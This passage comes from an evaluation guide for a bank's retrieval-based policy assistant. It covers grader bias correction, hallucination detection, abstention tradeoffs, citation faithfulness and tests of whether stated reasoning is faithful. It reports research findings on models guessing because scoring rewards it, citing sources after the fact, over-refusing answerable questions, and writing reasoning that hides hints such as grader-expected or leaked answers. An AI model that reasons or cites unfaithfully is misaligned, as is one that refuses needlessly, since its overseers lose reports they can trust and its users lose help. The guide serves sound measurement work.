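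A simpler correction uses two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. The grader flags some real errors and some sound answers, so

*flagged rate* = *true rate* × *sensitivity* + (1 − *true rate*) × (1 − *specificity*)

Expanding the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

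*flagged rate* = *true rate* × (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1) + (1 − *specificity*)

and therefore

*true rate* = (*flagged rate* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 8% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true error rate is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 4.0%. In 1,000 answers, the grader would flag 32 of the 40 that contain errors and 48 of the 960 that don't, so 32 of its 80 flags, or 40%, would be right.

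The correction depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 94%, the estimated error rate would fall to 2.7%, and at 96% it would rise to 5.3%. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point takes around 1,800 sound answers marked by people. The interval for the corrected rate must include this uncertainty. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between topics, so values measured on questions about fees may not apply to questions about sanctions.

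Some projects choose a strict grader on purpose. *Dr-CiK* (2026) used graders that usually rejected borderline material when they disagreed with the human majority. This is sensible for filtering a dataset, where wrongly rejecting an item does little harm. But when used to measure error, a strict grader overstates the error rate unless the evaluator corrects for its strictness.

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated marks with a small random sample of human ones. Suppose the grader flags 8.0% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it flags 8.2%, while people find errors in 4.2%. The grader overstates the error rate by 4.0 points in the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 8.0% − 4.0% = 4.0%. This corrects the bias without a separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity, but it does not always improve precision. With the grader described above, the standard error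 would be about 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 from the 500 human marks alone. A refined version gives the automated marks less weight when they are noisy, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points.

### Repeated runs and changed conditions

The 4.0% estimate comes from asking each question once. That is enough to estimate the average error rate, but not to tell whether the assistant always fails on 4% of questions or fails on every question 4% of the time. If the same questions always fail, the bank could look for the faulty passages, whereas if the errors are random, any answer might be wrong and a clerk who asked again would probably get the right one.

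NIST's *New Report* describes a comparable contrast between two benchmark tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical arguments. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. Their results on a given question varied less from run to run in the table task than in the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question.

Repeating questions is a poor way to make the overall error rate more precise. In Messing's safety data, doubling the number of responses would have reduced the variance by 39%, while repeated runs added little. The evaluator can spend most of the budget on different questions and repeat a smaller set, including those where an error would be critical. If the assistant answers a sanctions question wrongly one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time.

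Garcia-Lorite and Merino's October 2026 framework, which they used for the album and loan experiments, provides a way to organise the repeats. The evaluator runs one fixed task many times, groups answers with the same meaning and records each group's share of the runs as a distribution. The evaluator then changes one condition, such as the wording or a detail about the user, and repeats the process. One measure of the change is the total variation distance:

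*D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

where *p* and *q* are the shares of one answer before and after the change. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

In the album experiment, the split between the two albums moved from 90–10 to 36–64 when the user claimed to be American, so the distance is ½ × (0.54 + 0.54) = 0.54. Claiming to be Spanish produced a distance of only 0.10. The form of the question also mattered. When the model could answer freely, it produced ranked lists in which *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* did best overall and *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually came third or fourth. When asked for a single album, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* by a wide margin.

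A change in the distribution is not necessarily an error, since taste in music may vary with nationality. But a bank's fees do not depend on nationality, so if mentioning a customer's nationality changed the assistant's answer about the overseas payment fee, the evaluator would have found a fault.

The number of runs needed depends on how varied the answers are. At the highest temperature, the original question produced the same two albums in 50 runs and in 300. After the user expressed dislike for the favourite, 50 runs produced seven albums and 300 produced eleven. The extra albums were rare, so 50 runs were enough to show the main pattern but not every possible answer. The experiments used one small model, and the researchers grouped the answers by hand. They do not claim that other models would behave the same way.

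An evaluator can use the same comparison to find differences between the test and production environments. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that the two may give different outputs even with the same prompt and settings, and suggest that validators check for this themselves. The evaluator could ask each of 50 questions ten times in each environment and compare the distributions. Two batches from the same environment will also differ by chance, so the evaluator should measure that difference first. If the difference between environments is clearly larger than this, likely causes include a different document store, filter or model version.

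### Comparison with a simpler method

An error rate of 4.0% does not show whether the bank needs a generative model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend testing simpler methods that serve the same purpose. For example, a program could make a summary by selecting important sentences from the original, which might read more clumsily but would contain no invented sentences.

The obvious alternative to the policy assistant is a document search that shows clerks the relevant paragraph. The search produces no answers to mark, so the evaluator has to test the clerks as well. For each question, the evaluator could randomly assign some clerks to use the search and others to use the assistant, then mark what they would tell the customer and record how long they took. This would also show whether clerks correct the assistant's mistakes or repeat them.

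Small differences in such a test are weak evidence. Suppose clerks answer the same 200 questions with each tool and make 14 material errors with the search and 8 with the assistant. If 3 questions were answered wrongly with both tools, 11 went wrong only with the search and 5 only with the assistant. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The bank would need a larger test before concluding that the assistant reduces errors.

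The comparison should also cover each topic separately. The assistant might save time on questions about fees, where it makes few errors, while the plain search might be safer for questions about sanctions. The bank could then use the assistant for some topics and show staff the original policy for the rest.

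## Checking for hallucination

The error rate does not distinguish between a fee copied from an old schedule and a promise that appears in no document. To find hallucinations, the evaluator has to compare each statement in an answer with the passages the system fetched and with the facts.

### Unsupported statements and false statements

A statement can fail either comparison without failing the other. The invented assistant could produce all four combinations:

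| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The passages support it** | Sending money abroad from a branch costs £25 (current schedule) | It costs £20 (last year's schedule) |
| **The passages do not support it** | The family can order more copies of the death certificate from the General Register Office (no bank document mentions this) | The bank releases up to £5,000 for the funeral within 48 hours |

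The evaluator should record the two judgements separately because the faults need different repairs. Removing last year's schedule would correct the £20 answer but not the funeral promise. The statement about death certificates is true and may help the family, but it shows that the assistant sometimes adds material from its training, and the next addition may be wrong.

Strong models can be especially prone to giving answers that their sources don't support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a competition entry that answered scientific questions from retrieved documents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on the official leaderboard than a system designed to keep to its sources. But their answers were much less faithful to the documents, because the models relied mainly on what they had learned in training when the search results were poor. An evaluator who checked only whether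 the answers were relevant would have missed this problem.

Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an intrinsic example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word in the prompt has one. In a RAG system, the fetched passages are part of the prompt, so an answer that contradicts them is an intrinsic hallucination.

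### Why models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that this produces errors even if the text has no errors.

The proof turns writing into a sorting task. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can use it to sort statements into valid and invalid ones by choosing a cut-off. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly:

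*error rate in writing* ≥ 2 × *error rate in sorting* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which is usually small after pretraining. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is small. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the others. Its sorting error is then close to 50%, and its writing error can approach 100%.

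Facts that appear only once in the training text are almost as hard for a model to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times.

The second stage is supposed to correct such errors, but developers usually judge the results by accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can only help. If each wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than zero only if

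*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scoring on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Both rates also fell for the other three models. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would therefore reject the one that hallucinated less.

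The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The double-checking procedure now improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the procedure, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for errors is therefore not enough to stop it from guessing too often.

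*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects this explanation. It argues that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind current language models, which learns how words occur together and has no contact with the world. Where training text on a subject is thin, the model continues the pattern with something plausible. On this view, better scoring can make guesses rarer but cannot enable the model to detect that it lacks a fact. As evidence, the paper cites its own experiments, in which an external program prevented every false answer by checking claims against a structured store of facts and blocking those it could not confirm.

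That experiment shows that outside checks can work where a reliable store of facts exists, but it doesn't show that incentives are unimportant. The claim that models have no usable sign of when they don't know something also looks too strong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But the incentive argument is also incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes without measuring them separately.

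For the bank, the two explanations lead to similar tests. Its internal policies are private, so the language model probably never saw them in training and has to rely on the fetched passages. The risk of hallucination should be highest when the search finds nothing useful, so the evaluator needs to test that situation deliberately.

### Checking each claim against its source

The most direct method needs only the answer and the source text:

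1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Compare each claim with the source.
3. Mark it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

The bereavement answer contains four claims: the daughter must bring the death certificate, she must bring proof of identity, the bank releases up to £5,000 for the funeral, and it does so within 48 hours. The policy supports the first two and does not mention the others. A single mark for the whole answer would not show which claims are unsupported.

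The share of unsupported claims looks much smaller than the share of affected answers. Suppose 0.4% of the assistant's claims are unsupported and each answer contains five claims. If claims fail independently, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵ ≈ 2.0%

or about 1,000 answers a month. If unsupported claims always came five to an answer, only 0.4% of answers would contain any. The evaluator should therefore count affected answers directly instead of calculating them from the claim rate.

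The measured hallucination rate also depends on how the answer is split into claims. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models extract the factual claims from articles. GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article, and Gemma-27b extracted 14. One unsupported claim would be 4.5% of GPT-4o's total and 7.1% of Gemma-27b's. A bank that compares two versions of its assistant should split both versions' answers with the same model and instructions.

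If a language model splits the answers into claims and checks them, each five-claim answer takes one request to split and five to check, or 3,600 requests for the 600 test answers. At the 0.4% rate, 12 of the 3,000 claims in those answers would be unsupported. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of the supported claims would raise about 149 false alarms, so a person needs to read the flagged claims before anyone reports a rate.

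Claim checking misses omissions, such as a fee answer that leaves out the premium waiver. Like the faithfulness measure, it passes the £20 answer unless the evaluator repeats the check against current policy.

Comparing a claim with its source takes less computation with natural language inference (NLI), which uses a small classifier and needs no further requests to the large language model. The classifier receives a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest converting the contradiction estimate into a hallucination score.

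That score can miss an invented claim that no passage contradicts. No passage denies that the bank releases funeral money within 48 hours, so the classifier would probably choose "neither". *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) contains an extreme case, in which a faithfulness measure that counted only contradictions gave about 0.90 to answers based on retrieved passages but 0.98 to answers written with no passages. The evaluator should accept a claim only if a passage entails it.

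Entailment scores can miss unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined AI-written summaries of clinical trials and found a correlation of −0.06, effectively zero, between the average entailment score and the rating for unsupported claims. The paper recommends natural language inference (NLI) for spotting broad trends and human review for finding unsupported claims.

### Comparing several answers

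Other methods need no source text. They assume that a model asked the same question several times will repeat what it has learned well but vary what it makes up.

SelfCheckGPT measures how well each sentence of an answer agrees with several new answers to the same question. If all the new answers mention the death certificate but only one mentions £5,000, the funeral promise is suspect. Generating five extra answers brings the total to about six times the usual computation, and the comparisons add more. The method works with any vendor's model because it uses only text. It misses any error the model repeats, including the £20 fee if the search returns last year's schedule every time.

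Chain-of-Verification, a method for reducing hallucinations, can also detect them. A language model picks out the key facts in an answer, turns each into a question and answers the questions independently. The evaluator then looks for mismatches. For the bereavement answer, one question might be "How soon does the bank release money for a funeral?" If the new answer is that the policy sets no time, the original claim needs checking. An answer with five facts takes about seven requests: one to write the questions, five to answer them and one to compare the results.

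Chain-of-Verification fails if the model repeats its wrong answer or if the question contains the mistake. For example, asking "how soon" the bank releases the money assumes that it does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend the method without giving accuracy figures, so a bank that uses it should measure how accurate the method is on the bank's own answers.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. The evaluator asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other. If *p* is a group's share of the answers, the entropy is

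*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one answers in each. Then

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning would give zero. If all ten answers put the overseas fee at £20, the entropy is zero even though every answer is false. Consistency is therefore evidence of truth only if something else rules out a repeated error. The method also takes a fair amount of computation, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair may need an entailment check in both directions.

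Long answers can differ in many harmless ways, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) calculates entropy for one claim at a time. It draws 25 new answers and sorts them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. This method can still miss a rare invention. If one of the 25 repeats the funeral promise and the other 24 do not mention it, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, which looks reassuring. The evaluator should therefore also count the answers that support the claim.

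### How well the detectors work

Studies usually report a detector's accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows their results for answers based on retrieved documents, across four models, next to the overall results in *HalluScan* (2026) and *BEACON* (2026):

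| Detector | OpenHalDet, retrieved documents | HalluScan | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI against a source | – | 58% | – |
| SelfCheckGPT or a similar method | 54–71% (two versions) | 64% | 58% |
| Semantic entropy | 51–61% | Scores reversed | 60% |
| The model's own stated confidence | 60–68% | 69% | – |

In HalluScan, small models' correct answers varied more than their hallucinations, so semantic entropy gave the correct answers higher risk scores. Stated confidence was the best detector in HalluScan, but Li, Fang and colleagues found it generally weaker than comparing repeated answers.

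Semantic entropy can do better on other tasks. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores between 65% and 88%, depending on the model and dataset, with the highest on trivia questions. A detector's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on bank policy. Most of these tests also used small models, and in OpenHalDet a language model decided which answers were hallucinations.

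Generating more answers does not always improve detection. On retrieved documents in OpenHalDet, a score based on the word probabilities of a single answer achieved 62% to 74%, better than semantic entropy, which compares several answers, on all four models. The single-answer score requires word probabilities, which a vendor may not supply.

Repeated errors are the main obstacle to detecting hallucinations by comparing a model's answers with one another. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. When the wrong answers varied, semantic entropy achieved an AUROC of 82% to 92%. When all the answers repeated the same error, it achieved 36% to 54%, about the same as guessing or worse. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but no fewer repeated errors. Comparing answers may therefore catch a smaller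 share of mistakes as models improve.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions to which one Qwen model kept giving the same wrong answer. They also trained a classifier on the Llama model's internal signals as it processed another model's answers. On repeated errors in science questions, this classifier scored 87%, against 83% for one that used the answering model's own signals. An evaluator could run such a check with an open model, without access to the vendor's. But the check could miss an error if both models relied on the same outdated source, such as last year's fee schedule, and so both answered £20.

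The bank has an advantage over most of these studies because it owns the documents needed to check whether an answer is right. Its evaluator can measure hallucination mainly by checking claims against current policy, and use the other detectors to choose which answers people should read first. People should also read a random sample of the answers that no detector flagged, since those are the only evidence of what the detectors miss.

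### Current hallucination rates

Without access to sources, even the best models still give many wrong answers to hard factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer carries no penalty. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67. This means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

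The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is instead the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is about 12/21, or 57%, while the lowest rate, for versions of Gemini 4, is 4%. A reader who took 57% as the share of all answers that are false, which is about 12%, would overstate the problem almost fivefold. A model can also lower its rate by declining to answer. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and one that declined every question would score 0%.

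The ranking would also depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were nine points instead of one and Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same answers, its score would fall from 67 to about −29, lower than the score of a model that never answered. A bank that considers a wrong answer on sanctions much worse than no answer should not choose a model by a score in which one wrong answer cancels one right answer.

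Refusals can reverse how models rank on hallucination. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest as a share of responses (2.2%), because it refused almost a third of the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate as a share of packages (3.6%), about the same as the best model in an earlier study of 2024 models.

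Models still hallucinate when given source documents. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates in this setting from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a bank could buy now.

None of these rates predicts how often the policy assistant will hallucinate. AA-Omniscience tests what a model learned in training, but the assistant has to read documents that were probably not in the model's training data. These tests, like other public benchmarks, also leave out the assistant's search and the clerks' ambiguous questions. The prompt matters too, and the biomedical study attributed its steady faithfulness scores to an instruction to use only the retrieved passages and to point out insufficient evidence.

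*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, published in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, describes a pilot that is closer to banking but has similar limits. It reports that "structured governance" reduced the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot used 100 excerpts from publicly available financial risk documents and a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The abstract does not define a hallucination or state the unit counted. One output for each of 100 excerpts could not give 14.2%, so the researchers must have counted something else, such as claims or repeated runs. The reduction is large, but another bank cannot expect the same rate, because the pilot tested an old model on public documents and combined several controls whose separate effects are unknown.

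### Testing whether the system can decline

A system that always answers will invent something when its documents contain no answer. To test for this, the evaluator asks questions that the assistant should not answer directly:

| Situation | Question | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| No policy exists | Can a customer repay a loan in cryptocurrency? | The documents do not cover this, with a team to contact |
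| The product is invented | What is the withdrawal fee on the Harbour Saver? | The documents mention no such account |
| The question assumes something false | Which form waives the overseas fee for students? | The schedule waives the fee only for premium accounts |
| A detail is missing | What's the limit? | A request to say which limit |
| The evaluator has removed the answer | How much to send money abroad? (with both fee schedules deleted from a test copy) | The documents do not give the fee |

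The wording of a question affects how hard the test is. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. "What is the withdrawal fee on the Harbour Saver?" is therefore probably a harder test than "Do we offer a Harbour Saver?", and it is closer to what a clerk who misheard a customer would type.

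The evaluator also needs answerable questions on the same subjects, because a system can pass the first test by declining too much. In *PhantomBench*, models that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline questions about real ones. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the factual questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026). Instructions can also make a model decline too much. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was missing reduced its hallucinations to 0% in a 50-question test, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

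The evaluator should report two rates: how often the assistant answers an unanswerable question, and how often it declines an answerable one. Suppose the invented bank tries two prompts and 5% of staff questions have no answer in its documents:

| | Permissive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | 12% | 3% |
| Answerable questions declined | 2% | 10% |
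| Invented answers a month | 300 | 75 |
| Needless refusals a month | 950 | 4,750 |

The cautious prompt avoids 225 invented answers a month but adds 3,800 needless refusals, or about 17 for each invention avoided. That may be too many for questions about fees, since a clerk who gets no answer has to search the schedule by hand and may misread it. For a question about a sanctions hold, 17 calls to the specialist team could cost far less than one wrongly released payment. The bank could therefore use the cautious prompt for sanctions and the permissive one for fees, provided the evaluator tests each prompt on its intended topic.

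## Checking whether outputs can be explained

A system can give a correct answer for a bad reason, and an evaluator who only marks answers right or wrong would miss this. In the earlier loan example, the assistant gave the right answer but cited a paragraph about mortgages. To find such faults, the evaluator has to examine what produced an answer.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A local explanation accounts for a single output. A clerk checking an answer needs one that identifies the paragraph the answer is based on, while a customer contesting a decision needs one that gives the reasons for it and, ideally, some idea of what would have changed it. An evaluator who wants to predict how the system will handle new questions needs a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves as a whole.

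*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, makes a similar division. It associates global explanation with developers, validators and regulators, and local explanation with customers. It also suggests that a technical account may be useless to a layperson, who might prefer a counterfactual explanation, such as how much lower their debts needed to be for the bank to approve the mortgage.

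A language model is a poor source of counterfactual explanations for its own decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked leading models for the smallest change to an input that would reverse their own prediction. The changes they suggested almost always reversed it, but were usually much larger than necessary. A loan applicant might be told that an income of £60,000 would have been enough when £36,000 would also have been enough. The statement is true, but it could discourage the applicant from trying again. It would be safer to have a program vary the income and find the point at which the decision changes.

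An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. The mortgage citation had nothing to do with the answer, but it might satisfy a clerk who didn't open it. Asking people whether an explanation sounds convincing therefore measures only plausibility. To test faithfulness, the evaluator has to change something and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

### Word-level attribution

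SHAP and LIME are standard methods for explaining models that predict a number, such as the probability of default. Both estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. For example, an insurer could tell a driver how much of the premium came from driving history and how much from the type of car.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result:

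*value of input i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of inputs added before *i*, and *v* is the model's output for a given set of inputs. Suppose two passages both state the £25 fee, and *v* is 1 if the assistant gives the right fee and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever passage comes first raises *v* from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of ½.

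LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients show which parts of the input affected the output for inputs close to the original.

Neither method suits long text well. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so a credit model with ten inputs has 1,024, but a prompt of 1,000 words has far too many to test. Programs have to estimate the values from a sample of the sets. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list the amount of computation and the restriction to single words or tokens as weaknesses. The meaning of a text depends on how its words combine, and deleting "not" from a rule reverses what it means. The clerk also couldn't tell which rule applied from a list of weights for "fee", "abroad" and "branch".

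The output is a further problem because the methods can only explain a number. *ContextCite* (2024) describes the task in terms of the probability that the model would produce the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is very small for long answers. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%. The product also changes when the wording changes harmlessly, not only when the fee changes, and a vendor may not supply the probabilities.

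Treating whole passages as the inputs makes the calculation manageable, since five passages have only 32 subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) takes this approach but finds it feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step in its method also assumes the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents fetched for the same question tend to overlap.

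Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list other weaknesses that apply even to ordinary credit models. An explanation may misrepresent the model, a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation, and there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

### Source attribution

A citation is more useful to a clerk than a list of word weights because the clerk can open it. Evaluators usually measure citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, and citation recall, the share of all statements that have a supporting citation. In the bereavement answer, the policy supports only the first two of the four claims. If the assistant cites the policy for the first three, precision is 2/3, or 67%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%.

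The marker should accept any current passage that supports the statement, even if the marker expected a different one. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rescored published systems that cite passages from long documents, also giving credit for passages that state the same fact as the expected one. The correction reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems.

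Both scores measure whether a citation is correct, but a correct citation can still be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. A model may instead write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a document that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization. Some systems do it by design, writing the answer first and searching for citations afterwards, so the evaluator should ask how the assistant produces its citations.

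*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. A small model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the sentence did not cite, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

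The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Further training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. These rates show that the model often chose citations by matching words. They do not directly measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful, because the model might have used the Ledger article the first time and been distracted by the altered passage the second time. Larger models may do better.

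Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement on earlier work was to compare altered passages with unaltered ones. Wallat and colleagues had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, without making such a comparison. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model cited the passages 100% of the time without the added words, because they had chosen passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. With the added words, the rate was 79% to 90%, so the high rate is not evidence that those words caused the model to cite the passages.

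### A deletion test on the policy assistant

If a passage really produced an answer, deleting the passage should usually change the answer. Suppose the evaluator takes 200 of the invented assistant's answers, each of which cites one of the passages fetched by the search. For each question, the evaluator:

1. fixes the set of fetched passages, so that the search cannot replace a deleted one
2. deletes the cited passage and asks the question again
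3. restores it, deletes an uncited passage of similar length and asks again
4. records whether the meaning of the answer changed each time.

| Deleted passage | Answers that changed | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 150 | 75% |
| Uncited | 20 | 10% |

Deleting the uncited passage provides the baseline. Some of those 20 answers may have changed by chance, and others may have relied on a passage that the assistant failed to cite. The two rates differ by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 58 to 72. This is good evidence that the assistant usually cites passages that affect its answers.

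The result does not prove that any particular citation is faithful, since some of the 150 answers might have changed anyway. It also does not show that the answers are right. For example, deleting last year's fee schedule would change the £20 answer, because the assistant relied on that schedule.

The 50 answers that stayed the same need more investigation before anyone calls their citations unfaithful. Another passage may contain the same fact. For example, if the £25 fee appeared in both the fee schedule and a summary for new staff, deleting either one would leave the answer unchanged.

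Yuan and colleagues measured how much duplicates matter by hiding parts of long documents from four models. They tested each model on questions it had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place. When they hid only the location that the benchmark listed as the source, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy they had found, 20% to 53% stayed correct. Each figure comes from only 25 to 32 questions. Duplicates are probably common in a bank's documents too, since 14 of 26 questions about financial reports in the same study had a second copy of a required fact.

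The evaluator should therefore repeat the test on the 50 answers, this time deleting every passage that states the fact. If an answer changes, it depends on the bank's documents, though the test cannot show which passage the assistant used. That matters if the bank updates one passage but not another.

If the answer still does not change, the model may have learned it in training or worked it out from other text. Even when a fact appeared in only one place, hiding it left 11% to 33% of answers correct in Yuan and colleagues' study. To check, the evaluator can change the fact instead of deleting it, for example by changing the fee to £31 wherever it appears in a test copy of the documents. If the assistant still answers £25 instead of £31, it is getting the figure from somewhere else. This test is most needed for questions about sanctions and powers of attorney, because the law on them is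 public, whereas the bank's private fees are unlikely to be in the training text.

### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any model can explain an answer when asked. Both the reasoning and the explanation are generated text, like the answer, so they may not describe how the model reached its conclusion.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should admit this. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the usual measure, which in words is

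*admission rate* = *switched answers whose explanation credits the hint* / *all answers that switched to the hinted option*

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. A language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as crediting the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6%.

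| Hint | Credited, according to the judge | Credited, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

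A model's admission rate depends on the scoring method and the wording of the hints. The two methods differ most on the expert hint. A keyword search can count any mention of a professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Young's judge found that DeepSeek-R1 credited the hint in 74.8% of cases, but a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints, had found 39% for the same model.

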